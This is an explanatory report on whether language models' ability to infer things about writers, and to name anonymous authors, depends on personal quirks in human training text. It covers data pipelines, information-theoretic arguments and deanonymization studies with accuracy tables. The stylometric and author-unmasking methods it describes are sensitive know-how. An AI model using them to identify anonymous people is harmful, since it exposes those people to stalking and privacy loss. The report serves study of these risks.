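# Which language model abilities depend on the personal quirks of human-written training text

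## How models learn from human text, and how that text is changing

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire their abilities from text. Until a few years ago, people had written nearly all of that text, and people write differently from one another. They misspell different words, grow up with different dialects, and express anger in different ways, some with a few curt words and others with a page of cold politeness. A large collection of human text therefore contains a lot of information about its writers as well as their subjects. A model may owe some of its abilities to that information, such as telling where a writer grew up or noticing that the writer of a polite letter is furious.

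Developers are changing the text they use to train models. They discard most of the web text they gather and use models to rewrite part of what they keep, and some of the pages were already written by chatbots. Researchers largely don't know which abilities depend on the traces of human writers, or whether those abilities fade as the traces do. The answer matters for safety because an ability that helps a stalker identify an anonymous writer may also help an assistant notice that a user is in danger.

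### How a model learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a comma. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually followed. The measure of error is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token, averaged over the N tokens of the text:

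L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token adds one bit to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and three bits if the model gave it 1/8. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss. Nobody has to label the text beforehand. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes six open models, the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models treats each document as a dataset in which every token is the label for the context before it.

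Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token over a huge body of text. Four of the six K2-Horizon models were pretrained on 22 trillion tokens. The result, called a base model, can continue any text and already has most of the finished system's knowledge. Many developers then continue this training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text, a stage they call mid-training. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. In the K2 Team's recipe for its largest model, the model attempts tasks with, for example, a search engine or a simulated user. An automatic checker scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A final round trains the model to imitate demonstrations.

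Learning facts about the writer can lower a model's next-token prediction loss, just as learning facts about the world can. If a message opens with "hiya", for example, a model will usually have lower loss if it gives "mum" a higher probability than "mother" later in the message. Training should therefore teach models regularities about writers wherever these help prediction, though experiments are needed to measure how far this happens in practice.

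### What writers leave in a text

Take three invented tenants with the same complaint to the same landlord.

- Helen: "Boiler still out. Day 22. As I told you on the 3rd, there is a baby in the flat."
- Jodie: "hiya sorry to be a pain again!! any news on the boiler? no rush but its been 3 weeks now an we've been sat in our coats with the little un x"
- Prakash: "Respected Sir, I am waiting since three weeks for the boiler repair. Small child is there in the house. Kindly do the needful at the earliest."

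All three writers report that the boiler has not worked for three weeks and that a small child lives there, and they want it fixed. None of them says they are angry. The rest varies with the writer. Helen writes in fragments and gives dates, perhaps because she expects to need a record later, and she never asks for a repair. Jodie leaves out an apostrophe, and her "we've been sat" and "little un" suggest the north of England. She also writes "no rush", though her other details make clear that the repair is urgent. Prakash's "since three weeks" and "do the needful" are ordinary Indian English, though a reader who knows only British or American usage might take them for mistakes.

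In this report, "idiosyncratic signal" refers to such features, which vary with who wrote a text and in what situation, beyond what the content requires. A one-line summary of the complaint would preserve almost none of them.

### From web page to training text

Suppose the tenants had posted their messages on a public housing forum. Those posts would go through several steps before they could enter a training set. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, the company behind the open model Beam, gives unusually full figures for these steps.

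Developers begin with a crawl, a mass copy of public web pages. Reflection started from 245 billion pages from outside suppliers and Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive. An extraction program pulls the readable text out of each page's code and drops menus and other clutter. It keeps the tenants' wording intact but may remove usernames, signatures and posting times. A classifier then estimates the language of each page, so that developers can process languages separately or drop some of them. Dialect and mixed-language writing are most at risk of being mislabeled and grouped with the wrong language.

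Deduplication removes repeated copies of a text and keeps one. At Reflection, exact matching reduced 245 billion pages to 97 billion documents, and a search for near-copies then cut the general English web text from 100.8 trillion tokens to 47.0 trillion. Because one copy of each text stays, few writers disappear from the training data, but it contains less text from writers whom many sites quote.

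The quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which documents to keep, removes the most of the traces that remain. Reflection's rules, based on signals such as document length and average word length, reduced the 47.0 trillion tokens to 14.9 trillion. A classifier trained on a language model's quality judgments then left 6.7 trillion, so about one token in seven survived both rounds. Developers disagree about what quality is. When Reflection tested two widely used public classifiers on a small set of hand-picked documents, one scored 0.65 and the other 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Poolside, a company that builds coding models, describes a less strict approach in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). For the newer of its two models, it rejected 25.8% of web samples outright and deliberately kept some middling and poor pages for variety. Both companies' filters keep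 or reject whole documents, so Jodie's message is either included as she wrote it or left out.

Some developers, including the K2 Team, also remove personal data. They delete details that directly identify someone, such as a phone number, but leave quirks of wording such as "kindly do the needful."

The two remaining steps add text. One is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites human documents before training. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen instructions for doing this. One is "Rewrite the document as a clear, step-by-step tutorial"; others produce a table, a maths problem with a worked solution, or a Wikipedia-style paraphrase. These rewrites keep the facts but replace the writer's wording with the model's. A few instructions are meant to keep more of the original, including one for a rewrite in the original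 author's voice.

When a model generates text from scratch, it starts from a topic or task rather than a human document, so any personal traces in the result are the model's own imitation. Models also often repeat phrases. When the K2 Team had one write 259 million programming exercises, 73% ended with "Good luck!", and the team had to remove the phrase. To get more variety in one set of texts, it added randomly chosen attributes to each request, including mood, education level and writing style. It also measured how far its texts could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses well, and text from its final pipeline came close to natural web text on that measure. Compression is a good check for repetition, but it cannot show whether a model told to write in a certain mood writes as people in that mood do.

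### How much text developers generate

Synthetic text includes both rephrased text and text generated from scratch. Niklaus and colleagues call it a standard component of training, but the amounts differ widely. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion training tokens are synthetic, which is close to half. Poolside put the share for Laguna XS.2 at about 13%. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models trained entirely on synthetic text.

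Developers' labels can make the share of synthetic text look smaller than it is. The K2 Team describes its training mix as web-heavy, but its web category includes rewrites and question-and-answer pairs that models produced from web pages. About three quarters of the tokens it kept from Nemotron's web data, a public collection from the chipmaker NVIDIA, are synthetic. Nemotron data also make up roughly 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train the model in *Motif 3* (2026). One company's choices about rewriting can therefore affect the language of models that other companies build.

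Much less information is available about the most widely used models. In the summary that European Union law requires for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists synthetic data among its sources and ticks the box for more than 10 trillion text tokens. Anthropic describes the training mix of Claude Fable 5 as including "synthetic data generated by other models". The European form has a yes-or-no box for synthetic data, and Kieran Maynard points out in a commentary on the form that developers do not have to state proportions. AIAL, an AI accountability lab in Dublin, graded 38 such summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and gave most of them a C for transparency. It found unclear wording, particularly on synthetic data, and a summary from only one Chinese developer.

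Developers who explain their choices mostly justify them by benchmark scores. In tests by Niklaus and colleagues, small models trained half on web text and half on maths-style rewrites averaged 15.3 points over twelve benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for the best ordinary web dataset. Those benchmarks cover knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning, maths and tables, but not the ability to tell who wrote a passage or how the writer felt. Poolside tuned its mixture with an automatic procedure that raised one coding score by 43% and slightly lowered several commonsense scores. Poolside could see the decline because it tested commonsense as well as coding, but an ability that no test covers could weaken without anyone noticing.

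### Chatbot text in the crawl

Synthetic text also enters training data unintentionally, through pages scraped from the web. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (August 2026) analyzed 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. In the July 2026 snapshot, 10% of pages showed signs of AI authorship. Many pages in any snapshot predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and among pages dated after that release, the share was 35%. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a readable date, so the 35% figure is based on at most 1,500 pages, and Pew warns that dated pages are not a random subset of the web.

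Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found the same number with a different method. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive for each month from August 2022 to May 2025, took the earliest saved copy of each page and ran its longest paragraph through an AI-text detector. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

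The match between the two is less impressive than it looks. One figure is for new websites in 2025, the other for all dated pages since late 2022 that were in the 2026 crawl. And both teams used detectors from the same company, Pangram, so a blind spot in one study would probably recur in the other. (Pangram also gave Dolezal and colleagues a grant to use its product. They applied for it after choosing the detector, and the company had no part in the study's design.)

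A detector is a trained model that picks up on wording and sentence patterns common in chatbot output. Both studies count human text that an AI helped to edit, so the 35% can include pages with a human author. False alarms matter more for the smaller figure, 10%. Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when there can have been very little AI text to find, so false alarms could account for about a tenth of that figure. Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial detector, and the two agreed on 96% of them, though agreement is easy when most pages are plainly human. Pew's chance-corrected score was 0.61. If both detectors flagged pages at similar rates, that score implies that only one detector flagged roughly half of the flagged pages, so the totals are much more reliable than the verdict on any single page.

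AI text that the detector misses is harder to count. In trials by Dolezal and colleagues, the commercial detector made no errors on texts longer than 50 words, but each length band held only 20 AI and 20 human samples, and the trials did not include text reworked to escape detection. The study also drops any page whose longest paragraph has fewer than 100 words. This would exclude most forum posts like the tenants', and much other personal writing also has short paragraphs.

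Dolezal and colleagues also asked whether writing on the web is becoming more alike. AI-flagged sites were more similar to one another in meaning than other sites were, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. To measure similarity in style, the researchers compared three-letter sequences across pages. They found no significant link between that similarity and the amount of AI text (a correlation of 0.24, p = 0.17). But the measure is crude and they had only 33 monthly data points, so it is still unclear whether individual writing styles are disappearing.

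Neither study followed the flagged pages through a developer's filters, so their share of a finished training set could be higher or lower than their share of the open web. Some exposure to AI-written text is hard to avoid. Anthropic (2026) reports crawling the web for Claude Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026, entirely after ChatGPT's release, although a crawler in those years would still collect many older pages.

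### Keeping the changes apart

Filtering, deliberate synthetic text and stray chatbot text need separate tests because they affect the idiosyncratic signal in different ways. A filter removes some writers and leaves the others untouched, while rephrasing can keep every writer's subject matter but lose their wording. A researcher can test either of these choices by training two models that differ only in that choice. Chatbot text in the crawl is unlabelled, so a developer who wanted to exclude it would have to rely on a detector or use only pages from before November 2022, which would also exclude everything people have written since. All three changes have been going on over the same few years, so when a newer model is worse at reading its users than an older one, a researcher cannot tell from that comparison alone which change is responsible, or whether any is.

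## What it means for an ability to depend on personal traces in text

Suppose a developer's old model could tell that Jodie, the tenant who wrote "we've been sat in our coats", probably comes from the north of England, but the new model doesn't show this ability. The developer may have rewritten the text that would have taught the new model about northern speech, or post-training may have taught it not to output such guesses. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to define what it means for an ability to depend on personal traces, starting with what training rewards.

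### Why predicting text rewards modelling the writer

During pretraining, a model has the text so far but usually no label with the writer's name. Call the text so far h, the next token x and a possible writer a. The best possible prediction is then a weighted average over writers:

p(x | h) = Σₐ p(a | h) · p(x | h, a)

Here p(a | h) is the probability that writer a produced the text so far, and p(x | h, a) is the probability that this writer would continue with x. A "writer" can be a particular person, a kind of person (such as a speaker of Indian English) or a person in a certain mood. A model doesn't have to calculate the two terms separately, but its predictions are the best possible only if they match the result of combining them.

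The gain from knowing the writer is the amount by which the loss would fall. Its name in information theory is the conditional mutual information between the next token and the writer:

I(x; a | h) = H(x | h) − H(x | h, a)

H is the entropy, which is the average loss in bits of the best possible predictor.

Two hypothetical writers are equally likely to have written a text. One chooses "whilst" over "while" 90% of the time, and the other does so 10% of the time.

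| What the predictor has to go on | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the writer | 1 bit |
| One earlier choice by the same writer | 0.68 bits |
| Two earlier choices by the same writer | 0.59 bits |
| The writer's identity | 0.47 bits |

With no evidence about who the writer is, each word has a probability of 1/2, so the average loss is one bit. After one "whilst", the odds are nine to one that the text is by the first writer. The probability of another "whilst" is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the average loss falls to 0.68 bits. If the writer's identity were given, the average loss would still be 0.47 bits, because neither writer is fully consistent.

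Knowing who the writer is therefore reduces uncertainty about the first choice by 0.53 bits. A model in training can't get all of that reduction because it isn't told who the writer is. But it can reduce its uncertainty about the second choice by 0.32 bits if it infers from the first who is probably writing, and in this sense training rewards inferring the writer.

Now suppose a rewriter changes every "whilst" to "while" before training. The word is then the same whoever wrote the text, so the mutual information between word and writer is zero, and training no longer rewards the model for telling the two writers apart. The loss on these words also falls to zero, so a developer who watched only the loss would see an improvement.

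Predicting any one habit better lowers the loss very little. If this choice came up once in a thousand tokens, saving 0.32 bits each time would lower the average loss by about 0.0003 bits per token. But real writers differ in many habits, and a good guess about the writer helps to predict all of them.

Experiments on artificial data show that networks learn to make such guesses. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of coin flips. Each sequence came from one of two biased coins, which is the "whilst" problem in another form. Over training, the loss at each position approached the calculated loss of an ideal predictor. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that, in a similar setting, a linear map could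 recover the probabilities of the hidden states behind a sequence from a transformer's internal activity. Riechers and colleagues expect the same process in natural text, where a model narrows down the language, then the genre, the author and the author's attitude, but their experiments didn't test this.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) used a toy encyclopedia to study whether a language model infers who wrote a text. Some of the encyclopedia's authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article consists of ten statements by one unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 of these articles. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at an article's fifth token. The network also used this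 information when generating text. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for one type of author, it produced that type's statements 89% of the time. Andreas argues that web text has a similar structure, because most pages have an author with particular beliefs and aims, but accepts that real models infer these less cleanly.

The toy authors differ only in what they assert, though. Rewording every article would preserve those differences as long as its claims stayed the same. A language model can therefore learn to model writers without their quirks of phrasing.

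The ability does need training text from writers, or other sources, that differ. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same mixture formula with "concepts" in place of writers, where a concept is a set of rules for which token tends to follow which. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) gives writing style as one example of such a hidden variable. In the 2021 paper, networks trained on documents from five concepts could infer the concept behind a prompt from a few examples and continue accordingly. A network trained on only one concept gained nothing from extra examples. Text that a single model has rewritten in a single voice is closer to the one-concept case, at least in wording.

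### A definition, and three parts

An ability depends on personal traces if a model would be worse at it after training on the same content without the traces. As a formula:

D = E[M(T)] − E[M(T′)]

T is the original training text, and T′ is the same text with the personal traces removed and the content kept. M(T) is the score on a test of the ability for a model trained on T, and E is the average over repeated training runs. If the difference D = E[M(T)] − E[M(T′)] is above zero, the ability depends on the traces by that amount. If a developer removed the traces for a reason other than weakening the ability, such as improving benchmark scores, the loss is called "incidental unlearning".

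The definition adapts one from *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021), which compares models trained with and without a single document. The average matters because random choices made in training also cause differences between the scores of any one pair of models, as *TRAP* (2026) points out for the single-document case. Repeated runs take a lot of compute, so researchers will mostly have to measure D on small models.

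The mixture formula can be refined in the same way. If c is the content, the gain from the traces alone is I(x; a | h, c), the information that the writer's identity adds once the content is fixed. This is the whole gain in the "whilst" example and zero in Andreas's encyclopedia.

A single score can reflect a model's knowledge, its skill and its willingness to answer. To infer where Jodie is from, a model needs to know that "we've been sat" is common in northern England. To see that her repair is urgent although she writes "no rush", it needs a more general skill of inferring things about a writer from cues, which should also work on people and dialects that were rare in its training data. It must also be willing to state its conclusion. Knowledge and skill come mainly from pretraining, and post-training can change willingness while leaving them in place. The ability is then a latent capability,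 which means that the model picked it up without being taught it as a task and may not show it unless someone elicits it.

The difference between knowledge and skill shows up in artificial tasks too. The networks in Xie and colleagues' study failed on concepts absent from their training data, but they had seen only five. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), transformers learned to fit lines to data, and the researchers varied the number of tasks in the training data. Models trained on up to about 64 tasks did well only on the tasks they had seen, while models trained on many more could solve new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift across several kinds of task. None of these studies tested writers, but if the same pattern holds for them, a model trained on a few voices would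 recognise those voices, and only a model trained on many could interpret an unfamiliar one.

A single model's willingness to name an author can vary with how it is accessed. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked Claude Fable 5.2 who had written each of 1,258 Reddit comments. The model gave no answer for 323 of them when accessed through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when accessed through the programming interface. A researcher who had used only the coding tool could have mistaken reluctance for a lack of ability.

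### What each test can show

The easiest test compares accuracy with exposure, meaning how much text by or about someone the training data contain. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) did this for facts by counting the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The accuracy of BLOOM, an open model, rose from 25% with about ten such documents to above 55% with about 10,000. Questions with few such documents might be harder, so the researchers also checked people's answers on a second set of questions, and people did best on the rare ones.

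For writers, the same comparison mostly tests knowledge of particular people or varieties. It is also harder to interpret, because people who post a lot may write longer texts or keep to a niche subject, and either would make them easier to recognise even if a model had seen little of their writing.

Matched training runs deal with this by changing only the data. For a sample of questions, Kandpal and colleagues deleted the relevant documents, about 30% of the training set, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, so those documents were probably the cause of the original accuracy. But the deletion also meant that the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, and it was slightly worse overall. Rewriting text can also change a document's length or introduce mistakes, so a fair comparison needs a rewrite that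 has the same side effects but keeps the writer's voice, which is hard to arrange.

Matched runs can also reveal a lost ability that average next-token loss doesn't show. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated text from 32 artificial grammars. Some models saw labels for the grammar at the start of half their training texts, and others never saw any. On new text without labels, both groups had about the same next-token loss. But when the researchers tried to identify the grammar from the models' internal activity after five tokens, accuracy was near chance for models trained with three or five labels and much higher for those trained without labels. The labelled models were also much worse at continuing a five-token prompt grammatically, with 7% correct for three labels and none for five, against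 81% without labels. By 25 tokens the gap had disappeared. The labels had apparently reduced the models' need to learn to infer the grammar from very little text. An assistant reading a short message from a stranger also has very little text to go on, so average loss is a poor guide to whether it can still infer what the writer is like.

Masking changes the test text instead of the training text. It usually hides content words such as nouns and main verbs, which carry most of the topic, and keeps function words such as "the" and "of". *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) applies it to training text instead, to test how much an author-matching system can learn with little access to topic. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a separate small model on each of eight novelists. With the full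 text, every held-out book had its lowest loss under its own author's model. The models reliably picked up author-specific patterns for six of the eight novelists with only content words, five with only function words, and three with only parts of speech. Topic and style therefore both carry information about the author, and masking one leaves much of the other.

Another way to control for topic is to offer the model only candidate authors from closely related fields, as *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) did.

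Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, try to hold the content itself fixed. A model first rewrites a text in a neutral style. The researchers then measure how probable the original wording is given the neutral version, and how far that probability rises when the prompt also includes a writing sample by a possible author:

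gain = log p(text | neutral version, sample) − log p(text | neutral version)

This is close to a direct estimate of what the writer adds once the content is fixed. The estimate depends on the neutral version keeping all of the content and none of the style, and Miralles-González and colleagues concede that a neutral style may not exist. They also cite a study in which style features that were supposed to be independent of topic varied with it.

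### The TruesightBench proposal

"Truesight" is an informal name for a model's ability to infer things about a writer that the text doesn't state. *Truesight*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the evidence for this ability as mostly striking anecdotes and proposes a benchmark, TruesightBench, to replace them. The benchmark had not been built when the post was written, and the post invited collaborators.

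In one task, a model would choose a writer's native language, region, education or profession from fixed options. In another, it would pick the author of a snippet from a list of candidates. The model would also see altered versions of each snippet, with names and places masked, punctuation and capitals standardised, sentences shuffled or the whole text paraphrased. If accuracy stayed high after masking, names could not explain it. If accuracy fell to chance after paraphrasing, the model was probably relying on wording.

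The design also separates the three parts of an ability fairly well. It would test the model on texts by volunteers whose writing had never been in any training data, and on texts by public authors whose writing may have been. Success on the volunteers would point to general skill, and a higher score on the public authors would suggest stored knowledge. A model that declines to guess someone's first language in conversation still assigns a probability to "Polish", so the benchmark would use forced choices or measure the probability that the model gives each option. *Truesight* adds comparisons with random guessing, the most common answer, older statistical methods and people.

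The control that standardises punctuation and capitals would also remove Jodie's double exclamation mark and lower-case "hiya", which are part of the personal signal. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the model had been using the writer's quirks rather than an irrelevant shortcut.

A larger limit is that TruesightBench would test finished models, so it could show which cues a model uses but not which training text the model needed to learn them. To find that out, researchers would have to run the benchmark on both models from a matched pair.

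If one of the two models scores badly, researchers could train it briefly on a small amount of text with the traces intact and see whether the ability comes back. Quick recovery suggests that the ability was only hidden, but a capable model may also learn an easy skill from scratch in a few examples. To distinguish the two, researchers need to give the same brief training to a similar model that never had the ability.

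### Hard cases

A model can sometimes identify a text's writer from the topic alone. Desai and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on the problem in each of 34 recent research papers. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it was given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right for 76%. The increase from 53% to 76% can't all be attributed to style, because the full text also adds technical detail and citations. The 53% doesn't reflect topic alone either, because the authors wrote the abstract. Still, much of this ability would probably survive a rewrite that kept the content, and that part doesn't count as dependence on personal traces.

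However, content and trace aren't always easy to tell apart. Helen's complaint about the same broken boiler includes "Day 22". One rewriter might keep the exact count as a fact, while another might write "about three weeks" and lose the hint that she is keeping a record. So D has no single value until the researcher specifies what the rewriter must preserve.

Synthetic text in many personas raises a different problem, because a model could learn the general skill from it without human traces. If a generator keeps each persona's habits consistent through a document, the mixture formula still applies, and training rewards working out which persona is "writing". The model's knowledge would be less reliable, though, because it would learn the generator's portrayal of how people in the north of England write, including any mistakes. A researcher could train one model on the original text, one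 on the flattened text and one on persona text, then test all three on real people. If the persona model did as well as the one trained on the original, the ability would need variety among writers but not human quirks.

Finally, a user can put someone's writing samples in the prompt. The model then needs no stored knowledge of that person, but it still has to know how to use the samples, and ordinary pretraining gives it little practice. Developers usually shuffle documents, so two texts by one person seldom appear together. Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. They used its internal representations to judge single texts, for example to predict the star rating that went with a review. When they added earlier texts by the same author, scores fell on all six such tasks.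 They then trained the model further on documents grouped by author:

p(next word | this document so far, the author's earlier documents)

The new model with the earlier texts beat the original model without them on all six tasks, but only by 0.5 to 2.8 points. So a model that was never trained on Jodie's writing may still recognise it from samples, but its accuracy may depend on whether its training text let it learn to do this with other people's writing.

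## Naming the author of a text

Author identification means naming the person who wrote a text. It used to require a list of possible authors and samples of their writing. As of late 2026, the best language models can often do it from a single unsigned text, though mostly for people who have written a lot online. Of all language model abilities, this is the one most likely to depend on the quirks of human writers.

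### From word counts to "truesight"

In the best-known result of stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace concluded in 1964 that James Madison wrote twelve *Federalist* papers that both he and Alexander Hamilton had claimed. They relied mostly on function words, which writers need whatever the subject and choose without much thought. For example, Hamilton preferred "while" and Madison preferred "whilst". Later researchers trained neural networks to convert each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts by the same person. These methods still need writing samples from known candidates.

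A large language model may not need to be given samples of the candidates' writing, because its pretraining text may already include their work. Early "truesight" stories described GPT-4's base model naming the author of an unsigned passage, and in April 2026 journalists tried similar tests on Claude Opus 4.7. Such stories are weak evidence because people are more likely to share a correct guess than a wrong one, and journalists have published far more under their own names than most people have.

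A systematic test of an older model found much less ability to identify authors. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) built an agent on GPT-4.1 and asked it for 20 possible authors of each of 1,000 news articles. Although the agent could search the web, its list included the true author for only 1.2% of the articles. With a prepared database of journalists' articles, the figure rose to 78.1%.

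### One text and no candidates

In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models 18,677 texts, one at a time. The researchers asked for the author's name, the evidence and a confidence level. The models had no web access, candidate list or writing samples. To rule out memorised answers, the researchers used either reviews whose authors had never been publicly named or texts that appeared after the models' training data ended.

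The largest set contains reviews for ICML 2020, a major machine-learning conference. Hal Daumé III, a co-author of the study and a former program co-chair of the conference, ran those tests himself so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right author or, for papers, any one of the authors.

| Texts | Number | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
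|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Language-technology papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

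The ICML figures count a name as correct even if the first name is abbreviated or the middle name is missing. Fable's score is 50.2% if names must match exactly. The score also understates how well Fable can match reviews to their authors. When Daumé added the public list of 3,672 ICML reviewers to the prompt, accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of being listed. Fable therefore picked the right name for about nine in ten of the reviews whose author was on the list.

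The second set of private reviews came from four of the study's authors and two PhD students. Fable correctly named the writer of 68% of their ordinary reviews but only 31% of their meta-reviews, the shorter summaries that a senior reviewer writes. Opus identified the two most senior people in 66% of their ordinary reviews and the other four in 23% of theirs. Six people from one research community are too few to generalise from, but overall accuracy was almost the same on the ICML set, which has 3,342 reviewers.

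For the Reddit test, the researchers kept only comments of at least 200 words, which would have excluded messages as short as the three tenants'. They also dropped comments that contained the username or linked to a personal page. Active users wrote a disproportionate share of the comments, which raises the average. Fable identified 26% of the 860 users at least once.

The fiction results vary even more by author. Fable identified the author of all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-review site, but only 4% of the time for writers with no profile there. When it named Joyce Carol Oates as the author of a new story, its stated reasons were her sentence fragments, sentences opening with "For" and unquoted, menacing speech, along with the subject matter.

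The models' stated confidence was also a fairly useful guide to which answers to trust. On public texts, Fable's stated confidence was 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those answers were right.

These results don't show that training data caused the gaps between models, even the poor scores of DeepSeek, the only open model in the test. The models differ in many other ways, and Fable and DeepSeek ran at a higher reasoning setting than the rest. The trend over time is more informative, with Fable coming out less than two months after Opus and nearly doubling Opus's Reddit score. If filtering and rewriting are weakening this ability in Anthropic's models, other changes are more than offsetting the loss.

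### Whose writing the models know

Models can most likely name some writers and not others because they were trained on more of those writers' text. Desai and colleagues counted each Reddit user's posts and comments in the same forum over the year to May 2026. Fable identified the writer of 2% of comments by users with no activity there, 13% for users with 1 to 50 posts or comments, 33% for 51 to 200, 54% for 201 to 500, and 69% for more than 500. The 2% is a single comment out of 47, but even occasional posters were sometimes identified.

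The number of posts a person has written only approximates how much of their writing a model was trained on, because developers don't keep everything that people post. Fable named the writers of 79% of comments in a forum about the programming language C++, but only 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suggest that developers may collect more programming discussions to improve their models' coding. If so, this made people who post about programming much easier to identify, probably unintentionally.

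Nobody outside the companies can search the training data, so the researchers gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Opus named the right author for 92% of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, 20% of stories by writers it rated as moderately familiar, and none of the 91 stories by writers it rated as unfamiliar. On Reddit, these ratings predicted success better than post counts did. Given one account that Opus identified and one that it didn't, the identified account had the higher rating about 89% of the time and the higher post count 78% of the time. Gemini's ratings also predicted Opus's results on public reviews. Opus was right for 35% of reviews by people Gemini rated as familiar and 4.5% of the rest. The ratings therefore probably reflect how much public text there is by or about a person, rather than a peculiarity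 of one model.

A more direct measure gave a weaker link. For each ICML reviewer, the researchers counted how often the reviewer's name appeared near the name of a machine-learning conference in Dolma, an open training corpus. This count had a correlation of 0.31 with Fable's accuracy on that reviewer. But Fable's training data may be very different from Dolma.

More reasoning helped most with users who were only slightly familiar to a model. Fable's accuracy on these users rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 38% at the highest, while its accuracy on very familiar users stayed at 88 to 89%. The size of the gain is uncertain because Fable's slightly familiar group had only 19 accounts, but Opus and Gemini showed the same pattern. Tests of whether a newer model has lost this ability should allow long reasoning, because a low score at ordinary settings may reflect information that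 is hard to retrieve.

### What a correlation with exposure leaves open

By Bayes' rule, the probability that writer a produced the text h is proportional to a product of two terms:

p(a | h) ∝ p(a) · p(h | a)

Here p(a) is the probability, before looking at the text, that a given person wrote it, and p(h | a) is the probability of the text if that person wrote it. Training on a person's writing can change both. A model trained on thousands of comments by one user may model that user's style more accurately. It may also output that username more often, which would make it right more often about prolific users even if it had learned nothing about their style.

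Fable rated 39 Reddit users as most familiar, and for 93% of their comments it named the right user in all five repeated runs. It could not have told those users apart if it had ignored the text, so guessing can't be the whole explanation.

Other explanations are harder to rule out. Famous novelists may be famous partly because they have distinctive voices, and a model can learn a researcher's interests solely from what other people have written about that researcher.

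Even if the effect of exposure were entirely causal, it would not show that the ability depends on personal traces. If a developer rewrote every comment in the training data in neutral prose but left the usernames attached, the number of documents per user would stay the same, and a model could still learn each user's opinions, favourite examples and areas of expertise. The exposure results suggest that the ability requires training documents by or about the writer. Only matched training runs could show whether it also requires the writer's original wording, and none of the studies here included any.

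### How much is style and how much is topic

Topic alone can narrow down the author of a scientific paper. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, published in August 2026, gave two open models from 2024 the title and abstract of a newer paper and five possible authors. The better model chose correctly 42% of the time when the four wrong candidates came from the same field, and 69% of the time when they came from random fields, because the topic ruled most of them out.

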